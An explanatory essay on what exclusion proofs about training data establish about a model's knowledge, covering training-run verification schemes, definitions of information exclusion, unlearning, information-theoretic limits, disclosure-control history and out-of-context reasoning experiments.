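# Whether proofs about training data can constrain what a model knows

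## What does a proof that data was excluded from training establish?

An exclusion proof is evidence, which an outsider can check, that an AI model's training data did not include certain content. Developers of large language models may leave material out because it is hazardous, because its owner refused permission, or because it contains the answers to a test that will later be used to evaluate the model.

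Outsiders currently have little means of checking a developer's claim that it excluded data from training. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang observe that governance frameworks for the most advanced models depend on what developers report about their own training runs, because no technical method exists to check those reports. Even a perfect proof of exclusion would concern only the data, while the people who ask for one mostly want to know what the model can tell a user, which is several steps removed.

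### Training, memory and commitments

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that hold whatever the model retains from its training data. Training consists of many steps. In each step, the computer takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted each token, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The usual measure of error, the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A program called the optimizer makes the shifts and keeps running statistics on earlier steps.

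Training comes in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text, which can run to trillions of tokens (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023, *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*). Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights with a much smaller dataset, such as model answers written by people, or human rankings of the model's own answers. "The training data" is therefore several datasets, and a proof that data was excluded from one does not establish that it was excluded from the others.

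Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce training text word for word or nearly so. A model can learn a fact without memorizing any sentence that states it, much as a person can remember a novel's plot without remembering any of its lines.

In-context learning is a model's use of information in its prompt or in retrieved documents, without any change to its weights. For example, if a user pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks about its third clause, the model can answer even though the contract was not in its training data.

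A developer must commit to a dataset's exact contents before proving anything about it. The developer can do this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string. Publishing a dataset's hash commits the developer to its contents, because changing even one character would produce a different hash. For large collections, developers commonly use a Merkle tree. They hash each document, then hash the hashes in pairs, and continue until one value, the root, remains. To show that a document belongs to the collection, the developer reveals the hashes that link it to the root, about 30 for a billion documents.

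Proving non-membership, the absence of a document, takes an extra step, which is to sort the document hashes before building the tree. A missing hash would then have to fall between two particular neighbours. Revealing those neighbours and showing that they are adjacent proves that the hash is absent, provided the checker also has assurance that the whole tree is sorted. Because the check compares hashes, it only establishes the absence of an exact string. A copy with one comma moved has an unrelated hash, so the check passes even if the tree contains that copy.

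### Five claims

An exclusion proof for a string is the start of a longer argument about a model, which runs through five claims:

1. The string is absent from a committed dataset.
2. The developer trained the model on that dataset and on nothing else.
3. The information in the string is absent from the dataset.
4. The model's weights do not encode the information.
5. The deployed system cannot supply the information to a user.

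Each of these claims can hold while the next one fails. For example, a developer may commit to a dataset that lacks the sentence "Ilona Varga was born in Szeged", about an invented chemist (claim 1), and then train further on a second dataset that contains it, so claim 2 fails. If the developer trains only on the committed data, claim 2 holds, but claim 3 fails if a Hungarian newspaper in that data calls Szeged "the birthplace of the chemist Varga".

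Even if the training data excludes every passage that names her birthplace, in any wording or language, the remaining documents may still reveal it. One says she was born in the town where her uncle kept a pharmacy, and an old trade directory lists his pharmacy in Szeged. A model that combines the two has learned the fact although no document states it, so claim 4 fails. (Under a stricter definition of information, the two clues together already count as the fact, so claim 3 fails instead.) If the weights hold no trace of the answer but the chatbot can search the web, it can find the town in an encyclopedia, so claim 5 fails.

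If an early claim in the chain is false, the later ones may still be true. A sentence that appears once among trillions of tokens may leave nothing usable in the weights, and a system may refuse to state a fact that its weights hold. Exclusion proofs address claims 1 and 2 directly, but applying them to the other three requires further argument and measurement.

There is also a practical gap between claims 4 and 5. Chan and colleagues, who proposed a public trust to license training data, argued that the trust would have to verify that a developer had trained only on the trust's data and that the deployed model was the one that had passed this check. They suggested that the cloud provider confirm the second point by comparing a hash of the deployed weights with a hash of the verified ones. But they conceded that the trust can do little if only the developer has the weights.

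### Did the developer train on anything else?

Claim 1 needs only the standard cryptography above. Claim 2 is much harder. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) named the problem Proof-of-Training-Data. In its definition, a Prover trains a model on a dataset and obtains final weights. A protocol is valid if, with high probability, a Verifier accepts a truthful account of the run and rejects any account that names a different dataset, whatever feasible method the forger uses. The earlier Proof-of-Learning scheme, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for disputes over who owns a model, had to withstand only forgers who use less computing power than the original run, but a developer with something to hide might well use more.

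A government acting as the Verifier would need as much computing power as all the developers together if it routinely repeated their training. Hardware noise also means that two identical runs do not end in exactly the same weights. Choi and colleagues therefore ask the developer for a transcript containing the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during the run. The random choices of training, the starting weights and the order of the data, must be derived from a hash of the dataset. A developer who later changes a single bit of one document gets a completely different order, which no longer fits the checkpoints.

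The Verifier then tests whether each checkpoint bears the marks of the data that supposedly produced it. For a document d and weights W, the test computes

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

This quantity is highest, on average, at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on d, and then declines. Choi and colleagues call it memorization, in a looser sense than word-for-word reproduction. If a training segment looks wrong, the Verifier retrains it and compares the results. Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and on published checkpoints with up to a billion. With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting retraining.

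The memorization test can show that the model saw the declared data, but it cannot test for undeclared documents, because the Verifier has no copy of them. Retraining can expose additions. When Choi and colleagues mixed 5% of undeclared computer code into one segment of a run, the weights moved suspiciously far in that segment and the retrained version did not match. But a modest addition in a few segments would escape detection, and they state that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations. Anyone who wants to keep out a particular book or protocol needs to detect additions this small.

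Zero-knowledge proofs would replace these statistical checks with cryptographic ones. Such a proof convinces a checker that a computation ran as specified without revealing anything about the private inputs, here the weights and the data. The proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on a data-centre processor, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Pretraining takes a very large number of steps, each of which changes all the weights.

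Several recent systems avoid the computation needed to prove a training run by proving something else, and their names can mislead. The "proof of training" in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scales to 13 billion weights because it certifies only a committed model's score on texts that an auditor chooses afterwards. It does not involve the training data. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) offers a proof of "(non-)membership", which shows that a provider correctly ran a statistical test for guessing, from the model's probabilities, whether the model was trained on a text. The proof does not make the guess more reliable. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model's answers to an authorized dataset, also without proving the training run.

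Other designs come closer to claim 2. In ZkAudit, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it, the provider commits to the dataset and the weights, proves that training on that dataset produced those weights, and then answers auditors' queries. In principle, an auditor could ask whether the dataset contains a given string. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents proofs that a released model was produced by running a declared training program on public starting weights and a committed dataset. Any proof of exclusion then covers only the fine-tuning data, and whatever the public model had already learned remains.

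### A worked case: Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a method that falls between statistical tests and full cryptographic proof. Their system runs alongside ordinary training and writes a record for every step. Each record contains fingerprints of the weights before and after the step, a hash of the optimizer's state, and hashes of the batch of text. It also contains the hash of the preceding record and a signature made with a single-use key, so nobody can remove or rewrite a record without breaking the chain, which Liu and Sharma call a tape.

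A consistent chain of records could still describe training that never took place, so the system replays some of the steps. After the system fixes the record of a step, a pseudorandom draw computed from that record determines whether the system checks the step, so the trainer cannot know in advance which steps will be selected. In the experiments, each step had a 1% chance of being checked. For each selected step, the system reruns the declared update from the same weights and data and compares the result with the record. It also measures the size of the update program, because a large enough program could contain its own text and train the model on it without that text appearing in any batch.

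The fingerprint must take little compute, since the system calculates it at every step. The system multiplies each weight matrix by a small set of fixed random directions and hashes the products. Liu and Sharma prove that any change that leaves these products the same must alter more entries in each row it touches than there are directions. Changes to that many entries are easier to catch when a replay compares individual weights. A verifier who has the finished model can compute the same fingerprint and look for it on the tape, which links the released weights to the recorded run.

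Questions about particular text rely on a separate rolling hash. The system fixes a window of L tokens (32 in the example code) and computes a number for every run of L consecutive tokens d₁ … d_L in the batch:

H = d₁·a^(L−1) + d₂·a^(L−2) + … + d_L (mod p),

where p is a large prime and a is a fixed base. To find out whether a fragment was in the training data, the verifier hashes it in the same way and looks for the result. Two different fragments may, very rarely, share a hash, and the verifier would then wrongly conclude that the fragment was there. The opposite error does not arise for a fragment that went into a batch whole, because it always leaves its hash on an honest tape. This suits exclusion, where a false assurance of absence is the costly mistake. But the query is as literal as any other hash comparison. Replacing one token changes every window that contains it, and a fragment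 shorter than L has no hash at all.

Which of these checks a verifier can make depends on what the developer discloses. Liu and Sharma distinguish between open training, open weights and access through a programming interface (API) alone:

| What the developer opens | Confirm the declared training data | Confirm that given test data stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Data, training procedure and weights | Yes | Yes |
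| Weights only | No | Yes |
| API only | No | No |

API access is not enough to check an exclusion proof of this kind, because the verifier needs the final weights to recompute the fingerprint. A company that sells only API access would have to show its weights to a trusted third party before its customers could rely on the proof.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. For a model of 2.02 billion weights on two processors, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. They also simulated trainers who swapped, added or dropped sequences throughout the run. The system caught them with near certainty once the amount of altered data reached the level at which earlier research had found that planted data can corrupt a model.

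The guarantee is much weaker against a trainer who concentrates the cheating in a few steps, because the theorem behind it depends on the number of invalid steps, not the number of undeclared documents. Even if a replay recognizes every bad step it examines, a 1% replay rate has about a 0.7% chance of missing all of 500 bad steps, a 37% chance of missing all of 100, and a 99% chance of missing a single one. The theorem doesn't rule out that single step concealing many rounds of training on undeclared text. In the scheme of Choi and colleagues, such a jump would appear as an unusual distance between checkpoints, but the tape holds only hashes, and distances can't be calculated from them. An optional log of the model's top predictions at each step might expose the jump, and a higher replay rate would reduce the risk but take more computing time.

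The guarantee also depends on assumptions, most of which Liu and Sharma state. Standard hashes and signatures must be secure. The verifier must allow only one attempt per run and count an aborted run as a failure, or a trainer could keep trying until the replays happened to miss every bad step. The most demanding assumption is that the trainer cannot copy or imitate an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own machine and produces the secret parts of each record. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption and name a zero-knowledge virtual machine as the rigorous substitute. They tested the program only by having an AI coding agent try to forge a tape. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours, and they do not present this as a professional security audit.

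The starting weights matter most for claim 2. Liu and Sharma make no claim about what these weights already contain, so that the system can support fine-tuning. They rely on the verifier, who has access to the weights, to inspect them. If the run starts from random numbers, "nothing else" covers all of the model's training, but if it starts from an existing model, the tape covers only the training that came afterwards.

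These tests used models far smaller than the largest ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design for a dense model of 405 billion weights, about 200 times the largest that Liu and Sharma tried. The developer would publish a commitment to the architecture, dataset and starting weights before the run, and devices controlled by the auditor would independently record the traffic between machines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the training cost and that a deployable proof of concept would take around 36 months. Nobody has yet built the system, and the design does not cover reinforcement learning or the sparse architectures that many leading models use. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) address the claim that nothing else was used in training by monitoring the data centre from the outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually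 Trusted Processors* describes their method for committing to all information that enters or leaves it. Undeclared training data would then have to appear in the record or already be in the data centre.

### Four senses of "the model knows"

Claims 4 and 5 concern what a model knows, and it is disputed whether the word fits at all. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) draws on the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge and argues that some current models may meet its conditions. Measurement can proceed without a verdict, as long as each use of "knows" names a test. For a given fact or ability X, there are four such tests:

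- The model answers unprompted. Somebody asks a plain question, with nothing in the prompt that helps, and the model gives X.
- The model answers under strong elicitation. The tester rephrases the question, collects many answers, supplies worked examples or examines the model's internal computations.
- The model answers after a little fine-tuning. A small amount of further training, on X itself or on related material, is enough to bring it out.
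- The model answers with X in the prompt. It can read, explain and apply X when a user or a search tool provides it.

The results can differ widely for the same model. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared two ways of scoring candidate answers in three language models, one based on the models' outputs and the other on their internal states. The internal scores revealed more knowledge in every model, with an average relative gap of 40%. In the example above, a model might never name Szeged when asked about Varga, yet scores from its internal states might rank Szeged above every other town on a list. A developer who tested the model only with plain questions would report that the fact was gone.

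Success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Enough training on X will teach it to almost any capable model, including one that had no trace of it before, so what matters is how much further data and computing power the model needs. If it needs very little, the weights may have held something about X all along, or the model may have known so much about neighbouring subjects that X was easy to learn. The difference may not matter much to somebody who worries about misuse. Success with X in the prompt shows a great deal about what a deployed system could do and little about what the weights store, so it belongs with claim 5, and the other three tests belong with claim 4.

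From here on, we assume that claims 1 and 2 hold. The developer has shown that the string is absent from the committed dataset and that the model trained on nothing else, from its first random weights onwards. We set aside the doubts about replay rates and obfuscated programs and ask what this implies about the information, the weights and the deployed system.

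## What would it mean to exclude information instead of documents?

A hash comparison can show that a sentence is missing from a dataset, but a developer who wants to keep a fact out of a model has to account for every other sentence that conveys it. "The information is absent" can mean at least six things. In the table, D is the committed dataset, s is the unwanted sentence, and c is the work that s comes from.

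| Kind of exclusion | Exact condition |
|---|---|
| Exact string | No document in D contains s. |
| Near copies | No passage in D scores above a threshold t on a chosen measure of similarity to s. |
| Derivation | No document in D derives from c, directly or through other documents. |
| Topic | No passage in D falls under topic T, as a stated rule or classifier decides. |
| Counterfactual | Training on D yields the same distribution of models as training on the dataset that would have existed if c had never been written. |
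| Inferential | For every possible value x of the fact S, P(S = x given D) = P(S = x). |

Ilona Varga, the invented chemist, can serve as the test case for all six. Let s be "Ilona Varga was born in Szeged", a sentence from a biography of her. A later edition of the biography has "at Szeged" instead. The Hungarian journalist who called Szeged her birthplace relied on the biography. A schoolfriend who never saw the biography wrote in a memoir that Varga was born in the town of her uncle's pharmacy, and the trade directory that places the pharmacy in Szeged is also in the data.

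Deleting every document that contains s removes only the first edition of the biography. A filter that counts shared words also catches the later edition. But as its threshold is loosened, it would flag "Ilona Varga was born in Sopron", which differs from s by one word and names the wrong town, long before it flagged the journalist's Hungarian phrase. Filters that compare meaning do better across languages, but somebody still has to choose the threshold, and one loose enough to catch the schoolfriend's sentence would probably also catch many harmless sentences about childhoods and pharmacies.

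Excluding everything derived from the biography also removes the newspaper article, whatever its wording. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) uses a condition of this kind to define a "scrubbed" dataset for copyright purposes. To apply it, a developer would need to know who drew on whom, which is rarely clear from the texts. The memoir and the directory stay in the dataset because neither author used the biography. That suits copyright law, which allows independent creation, but a model could still learn the birthplace from either text.

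A ban on the topic "Ilona Varga" removes the schoolfriend's sentence, and a reader learns nothing about her from the directory alone. But it is hard to decide where the topic ends. Suppose a local historian of Szeged's pharmacies wrote that one owner's niece was born above the shop and won the national chemistry prize in 1931. A filter could reasonably keep this passage, because it is about a shop and never names Varga. Anyone who knows that Varga won the prize that year can then work out where she was born. Widening the topic to cover pharmacies, prizes or Szeged would remove a lot of unrelated material.

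The counterfactual condition compares models trained in the actual world with models trained in a world without the biography, instead of specifying which texts to remove. It compares distributions of models because two training runs on identical data produce different models. Suppose that, without the biography, the journalist would have asked at the parish office and printed the same birthplace. The model would then name Szeged in both worlds, and the condition would hold although the model knows the fact. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the dataset of a world without the biography, so developers delete the biography and whatever they can trace to it.

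Only the inferential condition refers to the fact itself. It requires that someone who reads the whole dataset and draws every conclusion it supports ends with the same beliefs about Varga's birthplace as before. It is usually the strictest of the six, but a dataset can meet it and still fail others. If D included a computer-generated list with the sentence "Ilona Varga was born in X" for every town in Hungary, the exact string would be present, but the list would reveal nothing about which town was hers. A dataset that never mentions Varga can still shift a reader's beliefs. For example, the reader may learn from other documents that Varga is a common Hungarian surname, and then favour Hungarian towns over French ones.

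### What retraining without the data removes

Researchers on machine unlearning, who try to remove the effect of particular data from a model after training, have run into the same ambiguity. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) separates two tasks that share the name. In concept-level unlearning, the developer wants the model to stop producing anything related to a subject, while in data-level unlearning, the developer wants to remove the influence of specific training examples. The usual benchmark for the data-level task, often called the "gold standard", is a new model trained from scratch without those examples. A developer who excludes documents before training already meets this standard, so the standard's weaknesses also apply to exclusion proofs.

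*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a developer might want to remove from a model. Observed information is data that the model received explicitly during training, such as the text "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". Latent information never appeared in training, but someone can derive it from the patterns that the model learned. For example, if the data includes the statements that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday and that Susan lives in Philadelphia, then Carlos's presence in Philadelphia on Thursday is latent information. The definition includes false conclusions, so this one would count even if Carlos joined the party by video call. Higher-order concepts are complex combinations of observed and latent information, such as "Spiderman", Cubism and mathematical reasoning. Bogen and colleagues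 concede that the border between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary.

Retraining directly targets only observed information. It may also weaken latent information, but nobody can guarantee this, because researchers do not fully understand how the two are related. Developers must therefore guess how much to remove. Deleting a single phone number may be too little, since a model that has seen many other numbers can still generate that one. Deleting everything connected with Spiderman would mean deleting comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. The same problem arises in safety. A reader can derive formulas for toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, but few people would accept a model without that knowledge.

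Bogen and colleagues also give the real example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. The training data included no unlicensed, in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still generate a recognizable Mickey Mouse because some of the licensed images were personal photographs of the kind that visitors take at Disney World. This single case doesn't show how often such leaks occur, but it does show that a developer can follow a strict rule about sources and still let in the content that the rule was meant to exclude.

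Some researchers deliberately leave the shared information in place. *LoTUS* (2025), a method tested on image models, deletes information specific to the removed examples and preserves "global" information that the remaining data also supplies. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defines its target similarly, as what the removed data contributes beyond the remaining data. By these definitions, a developer who removes the biography has succeeded even if the model can still infer Szeged from the memoir and the directory. This is a sensible aim for somebody who withdraws consent to the use of their data, but it does little for somebody who wants the model to lack the information altogether.

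### What the data-processing inequality guarantees

The inferential condition is very demanding, but it supports a mathematical guarantee. Stating it takes two quantities from information theory. The entropy of an unknown fact S measures the uncertainty about it in bits:

H(S) = −Σ P(S = x) · log₂ P(S = x), summed over the possible values x.

The mutual information between S and a dataset D is the amount by which reading D reduces that uncertainty, on average:

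I(S;D) = H(S) − H(S|D).

Suppose S can affect the weights W only through D. This means that, once D is fixed, the remaining influences on the weights, such as the random starting values, are independent of S. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(S;W) ≤ I(S;D).

The proof takes a few lines. The information that D and W jointly carry about S can be split up in two ways:

I(S;D) + I(S;W|D) = I(S;W) + I(S;D|W).

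I(S;W|D) is the information the weights add about S for someone who already has the dataset, and it is zero by assumption. I(S;D|W) cannot be negative, so I(S;W) is at most I(S;D). If the data contains no information about the fact, the weights contain none either. This holds regardless of the model's size, the training method or the skill of whoever later tries to extract the fact.

Suppose an observer has narrowed Varga's birthplace to 1,024 Hungarian towns and villages and considers them equally likely. The observer's uncertainty is then 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The developer removes a document that names the town, which would supply all 10 bits. Seven harmless documents remain in the corpus. In each, Varga recalls a detail of the place, such as the railway station or the river behind her school. Each detail fits exactly half of the places that the other documents leave open, so each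 document supplies one bit.

| Documents about the birthplace in D | Places left | Uncertainty left | I(S;D) | What the naming document would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| Seven harmless documents | 8 | 3 bits | 7 bits | 3 bits |
| Ten harmless documents | 1 | 0 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |

With seven such documents in the corpus, removing the naming document withholds only 3 of the 10 bits. The inequality is still useful to the developer here, because it implies that no model trained on this corpus, however large, can name the right town more than one time in eight on average. With three more documents of the same kind, only one town remains, so the naming document is redundant and even a sound proof of its exclusion provides no protection. The last column is also the "unique contribution" that data-level unlearning removes, and it shrinks as the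 rest of the corpus grows.

The guarantee applies only to the weights. If a user's prompt includes related knowledge, such as the year of Varga's chemistry prize, the model can combine it with what it has learned to produce a fact that couldn't be obtained from the weights or the prompt alone.

### Why the premise is so hard to certify

The conclusion that a model holds no information about S depends on two assumptions. One is that S reaches the weights only through D. Exclusion proofs help here by showing that the developer trained on the committed data and nothing else, which rules out most, but not all, other routes. For example, a developer who picks the best of several training runs by their scores on questions about S lets the answers influence the final weights, even if no run trained on them.

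The other assumption is that I(S;D) is zero, which nobody can establish by examining the dataset alone. Mutual information is a property of a probability distribution over possible facts and possible datasets, and a developer has only one dataset. To calculate I(S;D), somebody would have to estimate how likely this corpus would be if Varga had been born in Győr, in Pécs, and so on through 1,024 places. The schoolfriend's memoir would have been slightly different in each case, and so might the work of the journalist, the historian and anyone who read them.

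The calculation is stranger when S is a fact about nature. If S is a compound's boiling point, the calculation requires alternative worlds in which the compound boils at a different temperature and chemistry textbooks differ accordingly. The probabilities can instead legitimately represent what a particular observer does not know, but then a chemist and a novice would get different results from the same corpus.

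Even with an agreed distribution, the auditor could not check documents one at a time. Suppose one letter reveals that Varga and her husband were born on the same side of the river Tisza, and another that the husband was born on the eastern side. If half of the candidate places lie on each side, and the reader has no prior idea which side the husband was born on, either letter alone leaves the odds for Varga's birthplace unchanged. Together they rule out half of the places, so the pair carries 1 bit about S even though each letter carries 0. A corpus of a billion documents has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs to check, and a fact may depend on three or even ten documents that would each pass an individual inspection.

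The filter can also create a clue, because it uses S to decide what to delete and its output can therefore depend on S. If it deletes every passage that mentions Varga together with her true birthplace, her name will appear in the remaining corpus alongside many Hungarian towns but never alongside Szeged, the largest city of its region. A careful reader might find that gap suspicious.

A developer can certify that a dataset holds no information about a fact if chance settles the fact after the developer has committed to the data. For example, if a developer publishes a dataset's hash on Monday and somebody draws a random ten-digit number on Tuesday, the dataset holds no information about the number. Newly written test questions come close to this if their answers don't follow from older knowledge. The same approach doesn't work for hazardous knowledge or published books, which existed before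 the dataset and have left traces throughout it.

### Earlier versions of the problem

Statisticians met this difficulty long before language models. In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it. This is close to the inferential condition, with a person's private details as S. Dwork (2006) announced in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet a formal version of this goal in general, and Dwork and Naor (2010) gave the proof in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*. Dwork and Smith (2009) recall that they had tried and failed to prove a similar statement before they knew of Dalenius's paper.

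Dwork and Naor illustrate the result with an example. Suppose that a person's exact height is private and that a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An adversary knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The adversary learns little about her height from that fact alone, but can calculate it using the database. This works even if Gross is not in the database, so removing her record would not protect her.

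The proof turns the parable into a general construction. A useful database must supply answers that the analyst could not have predicted. Somebody who knows the database distils those answers into a nearly random string of bits, r, as long as the secret, y. They then give the adversary a version of y with a bit flipped wherever r has a 1. Without the database this scrambled string looks random. With it, the adversary can compute r and undo the flips. The two letters about the Tisza work in the same way, with a single bit. Dwork and Naor show that the adversary's chance of success exceeds that of anyone who has the scrambled string but not the database by at least

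1 − (γ + μ + ε + 2^−ℓ).

Here γ is the chance that the database contains no secret of the required length, μ bounds the chance of finding the secret from the database without outside help, ε is the imperfection in distilling r, and ℓ is the length of the secret in bits. When all four terms are small, the gap is close to 1. A second theorem covers databases that give only approximate answers, so adding noise does not remove the problem.

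Encryption routinely meets a very similar standard. Dwork and Naor explain that databases cannot, because a database's user is both the recipient and the eavesdropper, whereas the recipient of an encrypted message has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. A public chatbot has the same problem, since its developer wants it to be generally helpful to the people from whom it must withhold S.

The theorem establishes only that some piece of outside knowledge would unlock the secret; nobody has to have that knowledge in practice. Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived". They conclude that any discussion of disclosure must address what the adversary already knows. Dwork's alternative, differential privacy, drops the absolute goal and limits how much one person's record can change the results.

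Database managers call a more practical form of this difficulty the inference problem. A clerk who is allowed to see a department's total salary and the total for everyone except its manager can subtract to find the manager's salary. *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989) sorts the defences into conceptual approaches, restrictions on queries, changes to the stored data and changes to the answers. Restricting queries properly means considering each request together with the answers already given. This is feasible, if laborious, in a database with a fixed set of columns, where an administrator can list the sums that would expose a salary. Web text has no such structure, and nobody can list in advance the combinations of documents that would expose a fact.

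In the 1960s the United States government tested whether people could work out a secret from public documents. The National Security Archive (2025) describes the Nth Country Experiment, for which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory recruited a few physicists with recent doctorates in the spring of 1964. They had to design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. By the spring of 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered workable. Under American law, their results were secret from the moment they wrote them down.

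The organizers took some care to limit the physicists' information to the permitted sources, which corresponds to the first assumption behind the data-processing inequality. The physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because they might have learned from "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" whether they were on the right track. When the government later released the reports, its reviewers withheld the list of unclassified publications that the physicists had consulted, which was informative as a selection even though each publication was open to anyone.

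The experiment has limits as a precedent. The participants worked out a design from the public record, but it took them about three years instead of the one that the laboratory had planned. They were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and a member of the laboratory's staff doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. Unlike the wartime scientists, they knew from the start that such a weapon was possible. A design is also a long way from a weapon, and access to fissile material remains the greatest barrier.

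### Information that a learner can use

Mutual information ignores that cost. It measures what an ideal reader with unlimited time could conclude, so an encrypted message counts as full of information about its contents even if nobody can break the cipher. Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the reader's limits into account, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). One first chooses a family V of predictors, for example all the models that somebody could train with a given budget. The usable information that D provides about S is

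I_V(D→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|D),

where H_V(S) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing D, and H_V(S|D) is the lowest it can achieve with D. The loss is the same −log p as in training, in base 2 so that it counts bits. If V contains every possible predictor, the measure reduces to ordinary mutual information.

Suppose now that all ten harmless documents about Varga are in the corpus, so I(S;D) is 10 bits. Seven mention her by name. Using the other three requires two or three steps of inference through the lives of relatives, and no predictor in the chosen family can make them. The best predictor in the family spreads its probability evenly over eight places, so it gives Szeged 1/8 and has a loss of 3 bits. The usable information is therefore 7 bits, even though the corpus fully determines the answer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via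 Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that usable information depends on the learner's built-in biases and on how complex a function it can represent, as well as on the data.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the value can be negative in individual cases, meaning the predictor would have done better to ignore the input. This can happen after filtering. If the developer removes the biography but leaves an article that wrongly places Varga's birth in Pécs, a model may confidently name Pécs. The exclusion has then made the model wrong instead of merely uncertain, and a tester who counts correct answers couldn't tell the two apart.

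Even if no realistic reader could piece a fact together from trillions of training tokens, people might still be able to extract it from a model trained on them, so a developer can't treat the fact as excluded. The data-processing inequality fails for usable information, because processing can increase it. Decrypting a message adds nothing to the ordinary mutual information, but it makes the contents available to readers who could not break the cipher. Training can have a similar effect. A person with a library card might never connect the schoolfriend's memoir with a trade directory, but a model trained on both could make the connection in answer to a single question.

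The choice of V also has to match the person the exclusion is meant to stop. An ordinary user sees only the model's answers, while someone with the weights can also inspect its hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes those answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) applies this distinction to unlearning. It treats the sensitive content as a variable S and bounds the information about S separately in the outputs and in the hidden states. Changing the final stage of the model can make the information in the outputs very small, but under the paper's assumptions, the information in the hidden states stays above a positive floor regardless of such changes. The model could therefore appear to have forgotten S to an ordinary user but not to someone who can inspect its hidden states.

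The analysis concerns models that learned S and then unlearned it, so the floor does not automatically apply to a model whose training data never contained S. How much usable information about S a model trained on filtered data has depends on which clues remain and how well the model combines them. A developer can estimate this amount by testing the model, but would have to retest a larger model trained on the same data, since a more capable model may extract what a smaller one missed.

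## Can a model work out a fact that was removed from its training data?

In out-of-context reasoning, a model combines facts scattered across its training data to reach a conclusion that no training document states. To study how much a model can learn from the clues a filter leaves behind, researchers train it on the clues alone and then ask it for the conclusion they imply.

In out-of-context reasoning, the clues are in the model's training data instead of its prompt. If a user pastes the schoolfriend's memoir and the trade directory into a chatbot and asks where Ilona Varga was born, the model can compare the two and write out its steps, and anyone can read the clues and the steps afterwards. But if the user supplies only the question and the model answers "Szeged", the answer came from its weights, and a reader can't tell from the exchange which documents contributed or whether the model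 inferred anything.

The model may combine the clues during training, so that its weights link Varga's name directly to Szeged, or it may store them separately and combine them only when a question requires both. In the second case, a tester who asks one plain question could easily miss the fact, because the model has to make the connection while answering.

### Naming a city from its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) reported the founding experiments on the inductive form of this ability, in which a model infers a hidden value from many observations. In the paper's definition, a process φ_T generates training documents d₁ … dₙ that depend on a hidden value z without stating it. A different process φ_E generates test questions that depend on z but look nothing like the training documents. The prompt contains none of the training documents, so the model can do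 well on the questions only if it learned z during training.

In the best-known task, z is a city. Treutlein and colleagues gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337" and generated short questions and answers, each giving the distance or compass direction between one of these hidden cities and a known city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to the distances so that the model could not match them with memorized figures. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 25,225 of these examples, about 5,000 per hidden city. No example gave the hidden city's real name or its country.

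When asked which city a code stood for, the fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. They could also use what they had inferred. Given one dish eaten in the hidden city's country and four from neighbouring countries, they put 57% probability on the right dish, compared with 20% for random guessing.

A model might name Paris because Paris is famous. To rule this out, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often the models gave the same answer to questions about randomly chosen code names. A model that always said "Paris" would score the same on this baseline as on the real test. For the multiple-choice questions, the baseline was the model's score before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models consistently beat both baselines.

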